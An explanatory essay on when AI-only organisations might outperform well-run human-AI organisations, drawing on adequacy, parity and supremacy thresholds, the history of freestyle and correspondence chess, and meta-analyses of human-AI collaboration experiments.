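# When AI systems could outperform well-run organisations of people and AI

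## What is being compared, and where the thresholds lie

People and AI systems increasingly share the work of firms, laboratories and public bodies. For example, an AI model may draft a contract for a lawyer to correct, or write the code for a feature that a programmer describes. As long as each side is better at something, the two together can beat either one alone. In chess, a strong program now gains next to nothing from a human partner. Some researchers who forecast AI progress ask when the same could happen to a whole organisation, with AI systems working without people doing its job better than a well-run mixture of people and AI.

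A human-AI organisation is a firm, team or institute in which people and AI systems share the work. It is well run if each piece of work goes to whichever person or AI system does it best, and if people defer to the AI where it is better. The comparison is with an AI-only organisation, in which AI systems do all the operating work, including management, though people may still own the organisation and set its goals. Its workers would be AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or email.

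### What an organisation does beyond single tasks

Organisation theory gives a fairly exact account of what the AI side would have to take over. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, describe an organisation as several agents within an identifiable boundary, whose efforts are meant to contribute to a goal for the whole. They argue that solving four problems is both necessary and sufficient for an organisation to exist. Someone must break the goal into tasks, match the tasks to workers, give the workers a reason to do them, and give each worker the information needed to coordinate with the others.

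In a hypothetical firm that writes and translates manuals for makers of industrial pumps, writing a page about a valve is a task. But someone also chose to serve pump makers rather than, say, airlines. Someone split the manual into chapters, drawings and eleven translations, and gave the Polish one to the translator who knows hydraulics. When the customer's engineers change a seal in week six, all eleven translators have to be told. An editor checks the torque figures. Someone remembers that the odd warning on page 3 was added because a technician lost a finger in 2019. If a wrong figure wrecks a pump, a named person answers for it to the customer and perhaps in court.

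Checking, remembering and answering for results aren't listed separately among the four problems, but recent writing on AI agents emphasises them. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes to study the whole workflow of people and agents, including its memory, evidence stores and accountability arrangements. One question a manager should ask a vendor offering an "AI team" is which human remains accountable. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) treats structure as a means of control as well, because a hierarchy affects how freely each member can act and how members divide shared resources. The reward problem is different for AI agents. Puranam and colleagues derive it from the assumption that workers are self-interested and want compensation. AI agents earn no wages, so the remaining problem is getting them to pursue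 the organisation's goal rather than a convenient substitute.

Most measurements of AI concern tasks. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. A 50% horizon of ten hours means the system succeeds at about half of the ten-hour tasks in the test. It doesn't mean the system could stand in for an employee for ten hours, let alone run the manual firm for a week, where nobody divides the work into well-defined tasks for it.

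A single figure also hides what people in the field often call jaggedness, where an AI system far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well short at others. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra found this when she scored her own predictions for the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By mid-August several AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and she expected weak reliability and judgment to be a serious handicap in a project of that size. Organising a wedding is much closer to what an organisation does than solving an olympiad problem, because the venue, caterers, replies and seating chart all depend on one another and keep changing.

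### Why people with AI are the harder rival

Comparing AI with unaided people is of very little use here, because an organisation of people and AI can buy the same model at the same time as its AI-only rival. Each advance in AI therefore helps both organisations, and the AI-only one improves relative to the other only to the extent that the advance makes people less useful.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their outlook on this point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They treat chess as an exception because of the speed it requires. They say that most work doesn't require fast sequential calculation, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool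 for the fast part and people keep control of the rest. They predict that AI will far exceed human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

Even if they are right about capability, a comparison between organisations must also include what the people cost and how long everyone waits for them. Speed may matter more to an organisation than to any one of its tasks. No single page of a pump manual has to be written quickly, but if producing the manual takes forty successive decisions and each waits a day for someone's approval, the manual will be forty days late.

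### Three periods, and a test with money

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the ACS research group, divides AI progress in any field into three stages. The table's last column comes from a commenter on the post, who asked how best to spend a fixed budget on a project.

| Stage | Who does best | Examples as of 2023 | Best use of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human period | People clearly outperform AI, which may help a little | Research on AI alignment (making AI pursue the intended goals), high-level organisational decisions | All on people |
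| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams outperform both people alone and AI alone | Visual art, programming, trading | Some on each |
| AI period | AI outperforms people and does about as well as human-AI teams | Chess, go, shogi | All on AI |

Each field can thus go through two transitions, and the timing differs between fields. According to the post, some fields may never reach the AI period and others may jump straight into it. The post placed global supply chains in a cyborg period that had already lasted for decades, and "leading a company" in the human period. An organisation works in many fields, so its programming could be in the AI period while its sales still depend on people. The organisation as a whole would stay in the cyborg period for as long as any important part of it works better with people involved.

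The commenter's test is based on the effect of the next dollar spent. In the cyborg period, neither people nor AI would drop to a zero share of the budget even if its price changed ten-fold. In the AI period, moving one dollar from AI to people makes the result worse, either because that dollar would have bought more from the AI or because human input adds noise. An advantage of this test is that it can be applied to a firm's accounts, which the commenter suggested doing for quantitative trading and for coding. The accounts are easy to misread, though, because an input's share of spending reveals little about the effect of the next dollar. An AI laboratory may spend far more on computing than on researchers and still come to a halt without the researchers. The commenter also admitted that the test is not well formalised. Artists already use weak AI somewhere in their business, so someone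 has to define the core of the work before the test can be applied.

The AI period can therefore begin while people still contribute something, as long as the organisation would gain more by spending their wages on computing.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra divides the scale differently. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much output a field would lose if its people stopped working, and how much it would lose if its AI did. Here, Y is output with both, Y(A) is output with only the AI, and Y(H) is output with only the people. Her three thresholds can be written in these terms as follows.

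- Adequacy: Y(A) > 0. AI alone can produce something, however little.
- Parity: Y(A) > Y(H). Removing the AI would cost more output than removing the people.
- Supremacy: Y(A) > Y. Removing the people would raise output.

Farming has never reached even adequacy. If everyone stopped farm work tomorrow, the machines would produce nothing, so Y(A) = 0 and the loss from removing people is 100%. Cotra guesses that removing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to far more than 100% because people and machines complement each other, as a driver and a tractor are each worth much less without the other.

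Suppose the manual firm produces Y = 100 with its people and its AI agents, and that at first Y(A) = 20 and Y(H) = 60. On their own, the agents would produce a few manuals, most of them bad, which is enough for adequacy. The firm would lose 80 without its people and 40 without its AI, so it is well short of parity. Some years and several models later, Y(A) = 70 and Y(H) = 50. Removing the people would now reduce output by 30 and removing the AI would reduce it by 50, which is parity. Dismissing the people would still be a bad mistake, because the firm would lose almost a third of its output. Supremacy comes only when removing the people would raise output, as it would by 5 if Y(A) reached 105.

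Holding Y at 100 understates how much Y(A) would have to rise to match it, because better agents would also raise what the firm produces with its people.

In the terms of *Cyborg Periods*, the firm is in the cyborg period during both of its first two stages, since 100 is more than 20 or 60 in the first and more than 70 or 50 in the second. Parity is therefore a poor sign that people are about to become superfluous. The AI period begins around supremacy, though the definitions differ slightly. The 2023 post's definition requires only a rough tie between AI and human-AI teams, while Cotra's threshold requires that people make performance worse on net.

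AI can also reach parity without getting any better. If the writers in the manual firm forget how to work unaided and Y(H) drops from 60 to 15, then Y(A) = 20 is already enough. This is plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the cognitive capacities people need to oversee it. Parity therefore reflects how dependent people have become as well as how able the AI is. Supremacy doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on Y(H).

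Before she settled on these terms, Cotra used a rule of thumb that AI research is fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, or Y(A) > 0.75Y. The manual firm, at 70, has passed parity but would just miss this threshold. Cotra calls the 25% figure arbitrary and places the threshold somewhat beyond parity. In Planned Obsolescence's August review, she described parity more plainly as the point when the leading AI company would be better off firing its technical staff than getting rid of its AI agents.

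No one can measure Y(A) by observing a firm that uses both people and AI. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to agents that could barely do it. The numbers also depend on how much time the firm has to adapt. A firm that loses its AI overnight would do worse than one that has a year to hire writers, and agents would do better in a firm rebuilt around them than in one that had only removed its people. For supremacy, the sensible comparison is probably between two organisations with the same budget, each designed for its own workforce. If the manual firm dismisses its people and keeps the wages, Y(A) might be 97; if it spends the wages on more agents, Y(A) might be 103. Cotra seems to lean toward counting these savings, since her description of supremacy includes the overhead of dealing with people and the cost of their food.

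### Why deference makes the mixed organisation hard to beat

A human-AI organisation can make any decision that an AI-only organisation with the same AI would make, because its people can accept every recommendation. If deferring used no time or other resources, Y could never fall below Y(A), so supremacy would seem impossible. If the people also improved even one decision, Y would exceed Y(A).

A firm of people and AI can do worse than the AI alone, because people who defer to the AI still draw wages and take time, and they don't always defer when they should. Let v be what people add when they rightly depart from the AI's choice, and let c be what they subtract through pay that could have bought computing, delay, and wrongly overruling the AI. Then Y = Y(A) + v − c, and supremacy means that c is larger than v. In the manual firm at its last stage, people might add 6 by catching errors and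 lose 5 to delay, 3 to bad corrections and 3 to pay, which gives 105 + 6 − 11 = 100. If they only ever approved the AI's choices, v would be zero and they would be "pure deadweight", the phrase Planned Obsolescence uses for the human half of a chess team.

Most of the difficulty is in knowing when to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI's choice is better in 999 decisions out of 1,000, and people overrule it ten times to catch the one exception. They catch it, but make nine other decisions worse. The firm would have done better to leave the AI alone, unless the one good correction gained more than the nine bad ones lost together.

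*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no general method solves this. It considers yes-or-no questions on which two or more predictors, human or machine, each give a probability. All the predictors are calibrated, meaning that when one gives a probability of 70%, the answer is yes in 70% of those cases. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into one answer, for instance by averaging them or following the most confident predictor. Call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate predictor. The only reliable rules are those that, in effect, always follow the same predictor.

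A predictor can be calibrated across all its cases but not across those where it disagrees with other predictors. An editor who is 95% sure of her torque figures may be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong in most of the few cases where the AI disagrees with her. However, a calibrated predictor who is completely certain can safely overrule the others, so people could still be given the narrow job of correcting only blatant mistakes. An organisation could also get around the problem by collecting data on who was right in which cases and learning from it where each side does better, as a well-run one presumably would.

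This worst-case result applies to fixed rules for yes-or-no predictions, and many sensible combinations may do well in practice. It also doesn't refute the deference argument, since "always follow the AI" is one of the reliable rules. But v is zero under that rule, so only the costs remain.

It is hard for a person to be *completely certain*, and it may get harder. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives people roughly the role that the theorem leaves open: they defer, but they watch for evidence that the AI is mistaken or working outside its domain. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people get worse at this the longer they rely on the system. Theirs is a position paper, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the direction is clear enough: v shrinks, and bad corrections may become more common.

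Delay depends more on how human oversight is designed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who watch and step in for exceptions, and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall results. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and when there are too many decisions, people start approving them without proper review. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that a firm that insists on approving each decision may lose to a less careful competitor. People over the loop cause almost no delay but notice individual harms late.

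The AI-only firm must therefore beat the best version of its rival that still employs anyone. That version might have three employees instead of forty, who set objectives and review the figures once a month. Their pay and the delays they cause would cost very little, and averting one disaster every few years could make up for both. So an organisation might shed most of its people long before supremacy, and the value of the last few could then delay supremacy for quite some time.

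Organisations also differ in what they count as a cost. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model the choice between an employee and an AI agent by comparing C + λR for the person with C′ + λR′ for the AI, where C and C′ are the running costs, R and R′ are the risks, and λ is the weight that the organisation gives to risk. The AI's risk consists of unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation. They assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with skill than wages do, and they say that this is a premise, not a finding. Given this premise, AI becomes the cheaper choice above a certain level of skill, unless R′ is large enough to reverse the result, as it may well be in a hospital or a bank. The same AI can therefore be the cheaper choice for one organisation and not for another.

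### When people also supply the goals

All this assumes that someone can say what counts as output. That is easy for physical goals whose achievement an alien could verify, such as putting something into space or mining some ore. Cotra thinks people will be worse than useless for any such goal once AI and robots reach supremacy in the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants behind AI, meaning that removing people would raise the chain's output. Only part of a pump manual can be checked in this way. The torque figures are right or wrong, but whether the text is clear depends on the technicians who read it. Whether the firm should take on a weapons maker as a customer depends on what its owners want.

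If people supply the standard, removing them leaves nobody to measure Y(A), rather than lowering it. The commenter with the $1,000 budget noticed that even in the AI period, people's preferences and feedback would be valuable to a well-aligned AI, and wasn't sure whether to count that as part of the cyborg period.

The comparison can fix the goals first and cover only the operating work. Owners who say "serve pump makers, honestly and at a profit" are then left out of the comparison, much as shareholders are not involved in a firm's daily business, so an AI-only organisation can have such owners. This works as long as the goals stay fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the effort in outsourcing software goes into specifying what one wants, and they expect specification and oversight to make up a growing part of human jobs. If the owners of the manual firm have to decide every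 week what they meant by "honestly", they are doing operating work, and the firm is a human-AI organisation.

The organisation chart may not show which it is. In *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, Jadad (2026) looks at single decisions and asks who frames the problem, who can redirect the work, who decides and who answers for the result. His scale runs from Pure Human to Pure AI. At the Pure AI end, human participation would make the outcome worse, which is supremacy for a single decision. The arrangement just before that end is what he calls the Minotaur, in which the AI drives the work while people supervise, handle exceptions and carry the formal responsibility. He warns that people tend to keep the job titles and sign-offs after the real influence has moved to the AI. He doesn't extend the scale to whole organisations, most of which would occupy several positions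 on it at once.

His Pure Human end includes decisions that AI involvement would spoil. One of his examples is a chief executive who has decided to close a plant and has to face its workers. The executive's presence is part of what the organisation owes them, so Y(A) for that work stays near zero however good the models get, unless the workers change their minds about whom they want to hear the news from.

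## Chess: when the human partner stopped helping

Chess is the usual example of a field that has gone through all three stages, and it is unusually well documented because people, programs and mixed teams entered the same tournaments for years. The human period was over by May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then asked what would happen if people and machines played as partners. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the idea was to combine the strengths of both and reach a higher level of chess than anyone had seen.

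In León, Spain, in 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had previously beaten Topalov 4–0, but this match ended 3–3. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, an unsigned web history, attributes the result to the computers, which cancelled out Kasparov's superiority in tactics. Six games can't establish much, but the explanation is plausible, because being good at short combinations is no longer an advantage when both players have a machine that hardly ever overlooks one.

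The León events continued until 2002, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a page on the same site. León featured some of the world's best players, so it couldn't show whether the human partner had to be good at chess.

### What the people did

Freestyle tournaments could show whether the human partner helped, because they let anyone enter with any mixture of people, programs and hardware. Players call a chess program an engine and a human-computer team a centaur. The largest series, PAL/CSS, had eight online events between 2005 and 2008. In 2005 two amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, ordinary club level, used three computers to beat teams of grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov's much-repeated conclusion was that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone.

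Little of this process involved the human partner finding good moves. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the person mainly decided which program to follow when the programs gave conflicting advice. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed the Freestyle Battle tournament, adds several other jobs in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), such as deciding how long to think, which variations to analyse more deeply, and which move to play when the engine rates several as equal.

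Preparation also mattered. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) reproduces a game that Alcala, who finished second in the 2014 event, played against an engine running automatically. Another entrant had already beaten the same engine in the same opening. Alcala aimed for a kind of locked pawn structure that, in his experience, engines handled badly, and he spent about thirty moves improving the position of his pieces before he broke through. The team that finished ahead of him had four members, including a specialist in databases and opening books (the prepared move lists that an engine follows at the start of a game).

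A grandmaster's knowledge was therefore only part of what a centaur needed, and perhaps not the larger part. Sebastian Krakowski's research group compared the same players across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that using engines made the players' traditional skills obsolete but created new and lasting differences in how well people worked with the engines.

### How the advantage shrank

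How much human help was worth in the 2000s depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 highest scores for how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but they came out slightly behind on the average size of their errors. Average error seems closer to what decides games, since a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. Nickel reports that tournament results favoured the centaurs, though there were exceptions. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, a team running Hydra, a powerful multiprocessor machine, won the second PAL/CSS event after a last-round game against a centaur team.

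The 2014 tournament gives a more direct comparison. Its 30 entrants had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could choose in each round whether to play as a centaur or leave everything to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against unaided engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. If every decisive game had been a coin toss, the centaurs would have done at least this well about one time in twenty. They also had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. With Black they scored less than half the points. Nickel concludes that their advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

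The results also varied with the engine. Centaurs beat Stockfish 14 times and lost 8 times. Against Cryptic, a private engine on very strong hardware, they won 4, lost 4 and drew 22. These 30 games are a small sample, but they are consistent with the idea that better computing could replace the person.

People also caused losses that an unattended engine would have avoided. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games from the tournament in which a blunder clearly changed the result. Three of the five were mouse slips or mistaken inputs. In another game, Erdogan Günes missed a winning queen check because his engines rated the position as a draw and he believed them. He spent three and a half minutes on the move. Stockfish later took three minutes to find the win on an ordinary quad-core computer, so he might have found it by giving the right engine a little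 more time.

Three years later, the difference between centaurs and engines was hard to find. The 2017 Ultimate Challenge again offered $20,000 and admitted both. Juan Molina, a participant, calculated performance ratings after about 20 rounds and posted them in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. An engine called Zor had 2600, and the three best centaurs with a comparable number of games had between 2587 and 2589. That gap is too small to be meaningful over 20 games. Some of the weakest entrants were also centaurs. The ratings are only a rough guide because the tournament files sometimes recorded the wrong playing mode, though Molina tried to correct this.

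The players disagreed about what people could still contribute. In another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas Zipproth, who builds an opening book called Cerebellum, wrote that most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants. Jef Kaan said he still played better as a centaur, because he had his own opening analysis and could consult other engines where Stockfish misjudged a position. Molina replied that in the two games he believed Kaan had won, Kaan's opponents had chosen poor openings. He agreed that a centaur was still stronger, but by so little that whether to play as one had become a matter of style.

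In live games, the human contribution was modest by 2014 and barely detectable by 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

Even the job of choosing between programs now has an automated version. Cowen points to a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that combines up to ten decision-making programs, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program, did alone. Kasparov's remark therefore doesn't guarantee that people will keep the managing role. Better process did beat raw strength in 2005, but a program could also learn that process.

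### The dispute over correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the format in which people should have remained useful alongside engines for longest. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. In the world championship final that began in 2020, players had 50 days for every ten moves. A person can spend an evening questioning the engine's choice with almost none of the disadvantage that such a delay would bring in other settings.

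Jon Edwards, who won that final, has made the fullest case that people still contribute. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, denies that the best computers simply prevailed. His favourite evidence is a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov. On move twelve, Edwards moved a bishop in a way that appears to lose a knight. Engines rejected the move even after days of analysis. When Edwards started them several moves later, after a bishop sacrifice, they found that White was winning. A player who followed the engine's first choice would not have played the bishop move.

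Sceptics reply that the money a player's time is worth would buy more strength if spent on computing. Edwards offers some support for this, attributing Russian players' poor results in the Correspondence Olympiad primarily to sanctions that kept them from getting high-performance computers. But this only shows that having too little computing hurts. Edwards already had two servers capable of evaluating nearly 100 million positions a second, and it's less clear how much a third would have helped him. A participant in the 2017 freestyle event reported in *$20,000 ICUC* that his slightly overclocked desktop computer had come close to matching the many-core servers.

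Draw rates give a rough test of both claims, since anything that adds strength ought to win games.

| Event | Who played | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle Battle, 2014, after 18 rounds | Centaurs and engines | About 67% |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017, during the event | Centaurs and engines | About 89% |
| World correspondence final, 2020–2022 | People using engines | 88% |
| Many correspondence tournaments, 2025 | People using engines | About 98% |

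The finalists beat one another even less often than the 88% draw rate suggests. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* lists 17 decisive games out of 136, and one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of them. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws. By November 2023, all 55 completed games in the next final had been drawn, and a commenter in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) expected that the only win might come from somebody miscopying the engine's move. The 2025 figure comes from Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025).

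With 98% of games drawn, neither a cleverer partner nor a larger server can be winning many points. At this level, the claim that computing would add more than a person therefore looks about as weak as the claim that the person adds a lot. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because every finalist has both an engine and a human mind, and the human contributions cancel out if they are all equal. Edwards argues similarly that draws are common because every correspondence grandmaster has spent an enormous amount of time learning to work with engines, and he invites anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could do as well to prove it. Organisers could settle this by entering unattended engines in a strong correspondence event, as the freestyle organisers did in theirs.

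Still, Edwards's evidence is mostly old. The wins he presents as human achievements come from events that began between 2014 and 2017. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he places such wins in the time before engines based on neural networks, which he says changed everything. Of his two wins in the final, one came from a clerical error and the other was against Bock. His example of what people can still try is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov, in which he planned to lure a black pawn forward step by step. Getting the pawn to the first of the squares he wanted took 37 moves. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He had to change plans, and the game was drawn.

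The human contribution probably lasted a few years longer in correspondence chess than in live play, and then mostly disappeared there too. That puts chess in the AI period, though not clearly past Cotra's supremacy threshold. Mouse slips are some evidence that people make the result worse in live games, but a careful correspondence player can accept the engine's move without making it worse.

### Why chess was easy to hand over

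Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and even taxi drivers to come under pressure within a decade. Whether he is right depends on how much their work resembles chess.

The goal of a chess game is fixed before it starts, so nobody has to clarify for the engine what counts as winning or check whether a win would conflict with other aims. Feedback is easy to get and exact. Every game ends in an undisputed result, a program can play as many games as its developers can pay for, and databases called tablebases contain the correct result for positions with seven pieces or fewer. No one outside the game has to agree to a move or trust the player who makes it.

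These conditions also made it easy to find out when people had stopped helping. Anyone could let an engine play alone and see how it scored, at the risk of losing a point. The pump-manual firm from the previous section would have to dismiss its staff to run the same experiment. It would also get perhaps four results a year, in a market that changes between them, whereas 96 games were barely enough to detect the centaurs' lead in 2014.

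Some of the firm's work resembles chess, such as the torque figures, which a program could test on a bench any number of times. But the firm finds out slowly, if at all, whether a technician understood a warning. Its customers change their minds about what they want, and some insist on talking to a person.

Case (2018), in *How To Become A Centaur*, emphasises instead that chess is zero-sum, while in most of the world both sides can win. This seems less important here, because two firms can both profit from a deal even if neither employs anyone. Case also hopes people will keep some advantage because the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning implies that no method beats chance on all possible problems. (This is not the similarly named theorem by Peng and colleagues.) But organisations face only a tiny part of all possible problems, and the theorem doesn't show whether people will be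 better at any of those.

In chess, better play also stops improving results once both sides defend almost perfectly, because the game is then a draw whatever else a person contributes. Most businesses are nowhere near such a limit, and a small improvement in judgment can still win a customer. A person's remaining advantage, or an AI system's advantage, could therefore stay valuable for longer than it did in chess.

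Even in chess, people still decided what counts as success. During the 2017 tournament the organisers "clarified" how they would break ties, and Molina objected that this changed the rules. The ICCF has tried prescribed openings at a high level, as players discuss in Uski's thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*. In November 2025 Nickel started a 78-game test of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, in which a player who draws with more material on the board gets three points and the opponent gets one. A reader objected that material isn't always an advantage and that players would stop making sacrifices. More computing could help settle the first point, but it is up to the players to decide whether chess should reward sacrifices.

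## Experiments on people working with AI: when a human lowers the result

The freestyle chess tournaments pitted human-computer teams against engines playing alone, and researchers have made similar comparisons for many other tasks, from spotting fake hotel reviews to writing code. A complete experiment has three arms: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the people alone, or Y > Y(H) in the notation used for Cotra's thresholds. Synergy means that it does better than either the people or the AI alone, or Y > Y(H) and Y > Y(A). If the combination does worse than the AI alone, or Y(A) > Y, the AI has reached supremacy on that task, at least with those people and that way of working together.

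Most experiments can't show whether a human lowers the result, because they have no AI-only arm. They compare people who have the AI with people who don't. That comparison helps a firm decide whether to buy the AI, but it doesn't show whether the firm still needs the people.

### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled hundreds of experiments on generative AI and had AI agents do nearly all the work. The researchers decided in advance that a paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and report scores for people alone and for people with AI. In June 2026 they searched two databases and collected the studies from twelve earlier reviews, which gave 1,759 records. An agent then followed the citations to and from every paper that qualified, and by late October the pool had grown to 15,495. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts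 and kept 2,403. Another agent looked for the full texts and accepted 420 papers.

From each paper, the agent extracted the average scores, their spread and the number of participants. It also coded features such as the type of task and whether the person and the AI divided the work. One paper may test several arrangements or use several measures of success, so the 420 papers yielded 1,955 results, called effect sizes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company also rechecked 30 per stage, agreeing with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. It found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. These checks were too small to show how many suitable papers the agents missed.

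The results are in units of Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of scores within a group), with a small correction for small samples. For example, if people average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 75, then g is about 0.5. This unit allows researchers to pool accuracy, speed and quality ratings, although the same g may matter far more to a firm on one of these measures than on another.

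The same three researchers had done an earlier analysis by hand, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It included only experiments with all three arms, and most of the AI systems in them were not generative.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, of which 54 tested the AI alone |
| Augmentation | g = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
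| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI made people better at their tasks, but the combination did worse than the better partner alone. On the 70-point test, g = 0.53 would raise people's scores to about 75, while g = −0.35 would leave the combination 3.5 points below the better partner. Almost none of the studies appear in both collections, so the second analysis is close to an independent replication. The second analysis doesn't show that human-AI teams have become worse, because the two intervals for synergy overlap and the newer estimate is −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

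The combination also did well in some experiments and badly in others, which the averages don't show. In the 2026 analysis, chance differences between samples can't explain about 94% of the variation in synergy. The augmentation figure may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The same test showed no clear sign of this for synergy.

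The synergy measure is also slightly biased against the combination. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, so if a person and an AI are about equally good, the combination is compared with whichever one scored higher by luck. A firm has to choose before it knows the result. The bias is probably small where the AI is far ahead.

### Which combinations gained

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended most on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Results also varied by type of task. Decision tasks, in which participants choose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss of 0.27, while creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to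 chance, but the statistical evidence that the two types of task differ is stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let each partner do what it is good at, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In their 2026 data, AI alone was well ahead of people in decision tasks but about equal to them in creation tasks, so some of the difference between task types may also come from how AI and people compared when working alone. If so, human-AI teams would lose their advantage in creative work as AI overtook people there too.

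The 2026 analysis also found more augmentation when the AI was the stronger partner. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads for future experiments, because the features overlap across studies and they didn't correct for testing so many of them. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Those averaged a gain of 0.22, with an interval wide enough to include a sizeable loss.

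### How a person lowers the result

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its view and a person made the final decision. The arithmetic of this arrangement is simple. Suppose the AI answers every case, and the person either accepts its answer or overrides it by deciding the case without it. Let A be the AI's accuracy over all cases and r the share of cases that people override. On those cases, let h be the people's accuracy and a the accuracy the AI would have had. On all the other cases the team is exactly as accurate as the AI, so only the overridden cases can change the result:

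Team accuracy = A + r × (h − a)

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and people override it in 20% of cases, getting 75% of those right where the AI would have got 85%. The team's accuracy is then 0.90 + 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.85) = 0.88. Out of 1,000 cases, people decide 200 and get 150 right where the AI would have got 170, so the team gets 880 right instead of 900. The people chose cases that were harder than average for the AI, but it would still have been more accurate than they were on those cases.

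Someone who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result by overriding it only where it is less accurate than they are, because the formula doesn't include people's accuracy over all cases. If overriding means reversing the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, either the person or the AI must be right, so people help only if they are right in more than half of the answers they reverse.

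In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. The design and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. Participants saw each case with the AI's prediction and, in some versions, a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%.

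For the hotel reviews, r × (h − a) must have been −0.04. If participants reversed the AI's verdict on a fifth of the reviews, for example, they were right in 40% of those reversals. For the bird pictures, the value was +0.17. The AI was wrong on 27% of the pictures, so participants must have corrected nearly two-thirds of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, which would explain why the sign of the result depends so much on whether the human or the AI is better alone.

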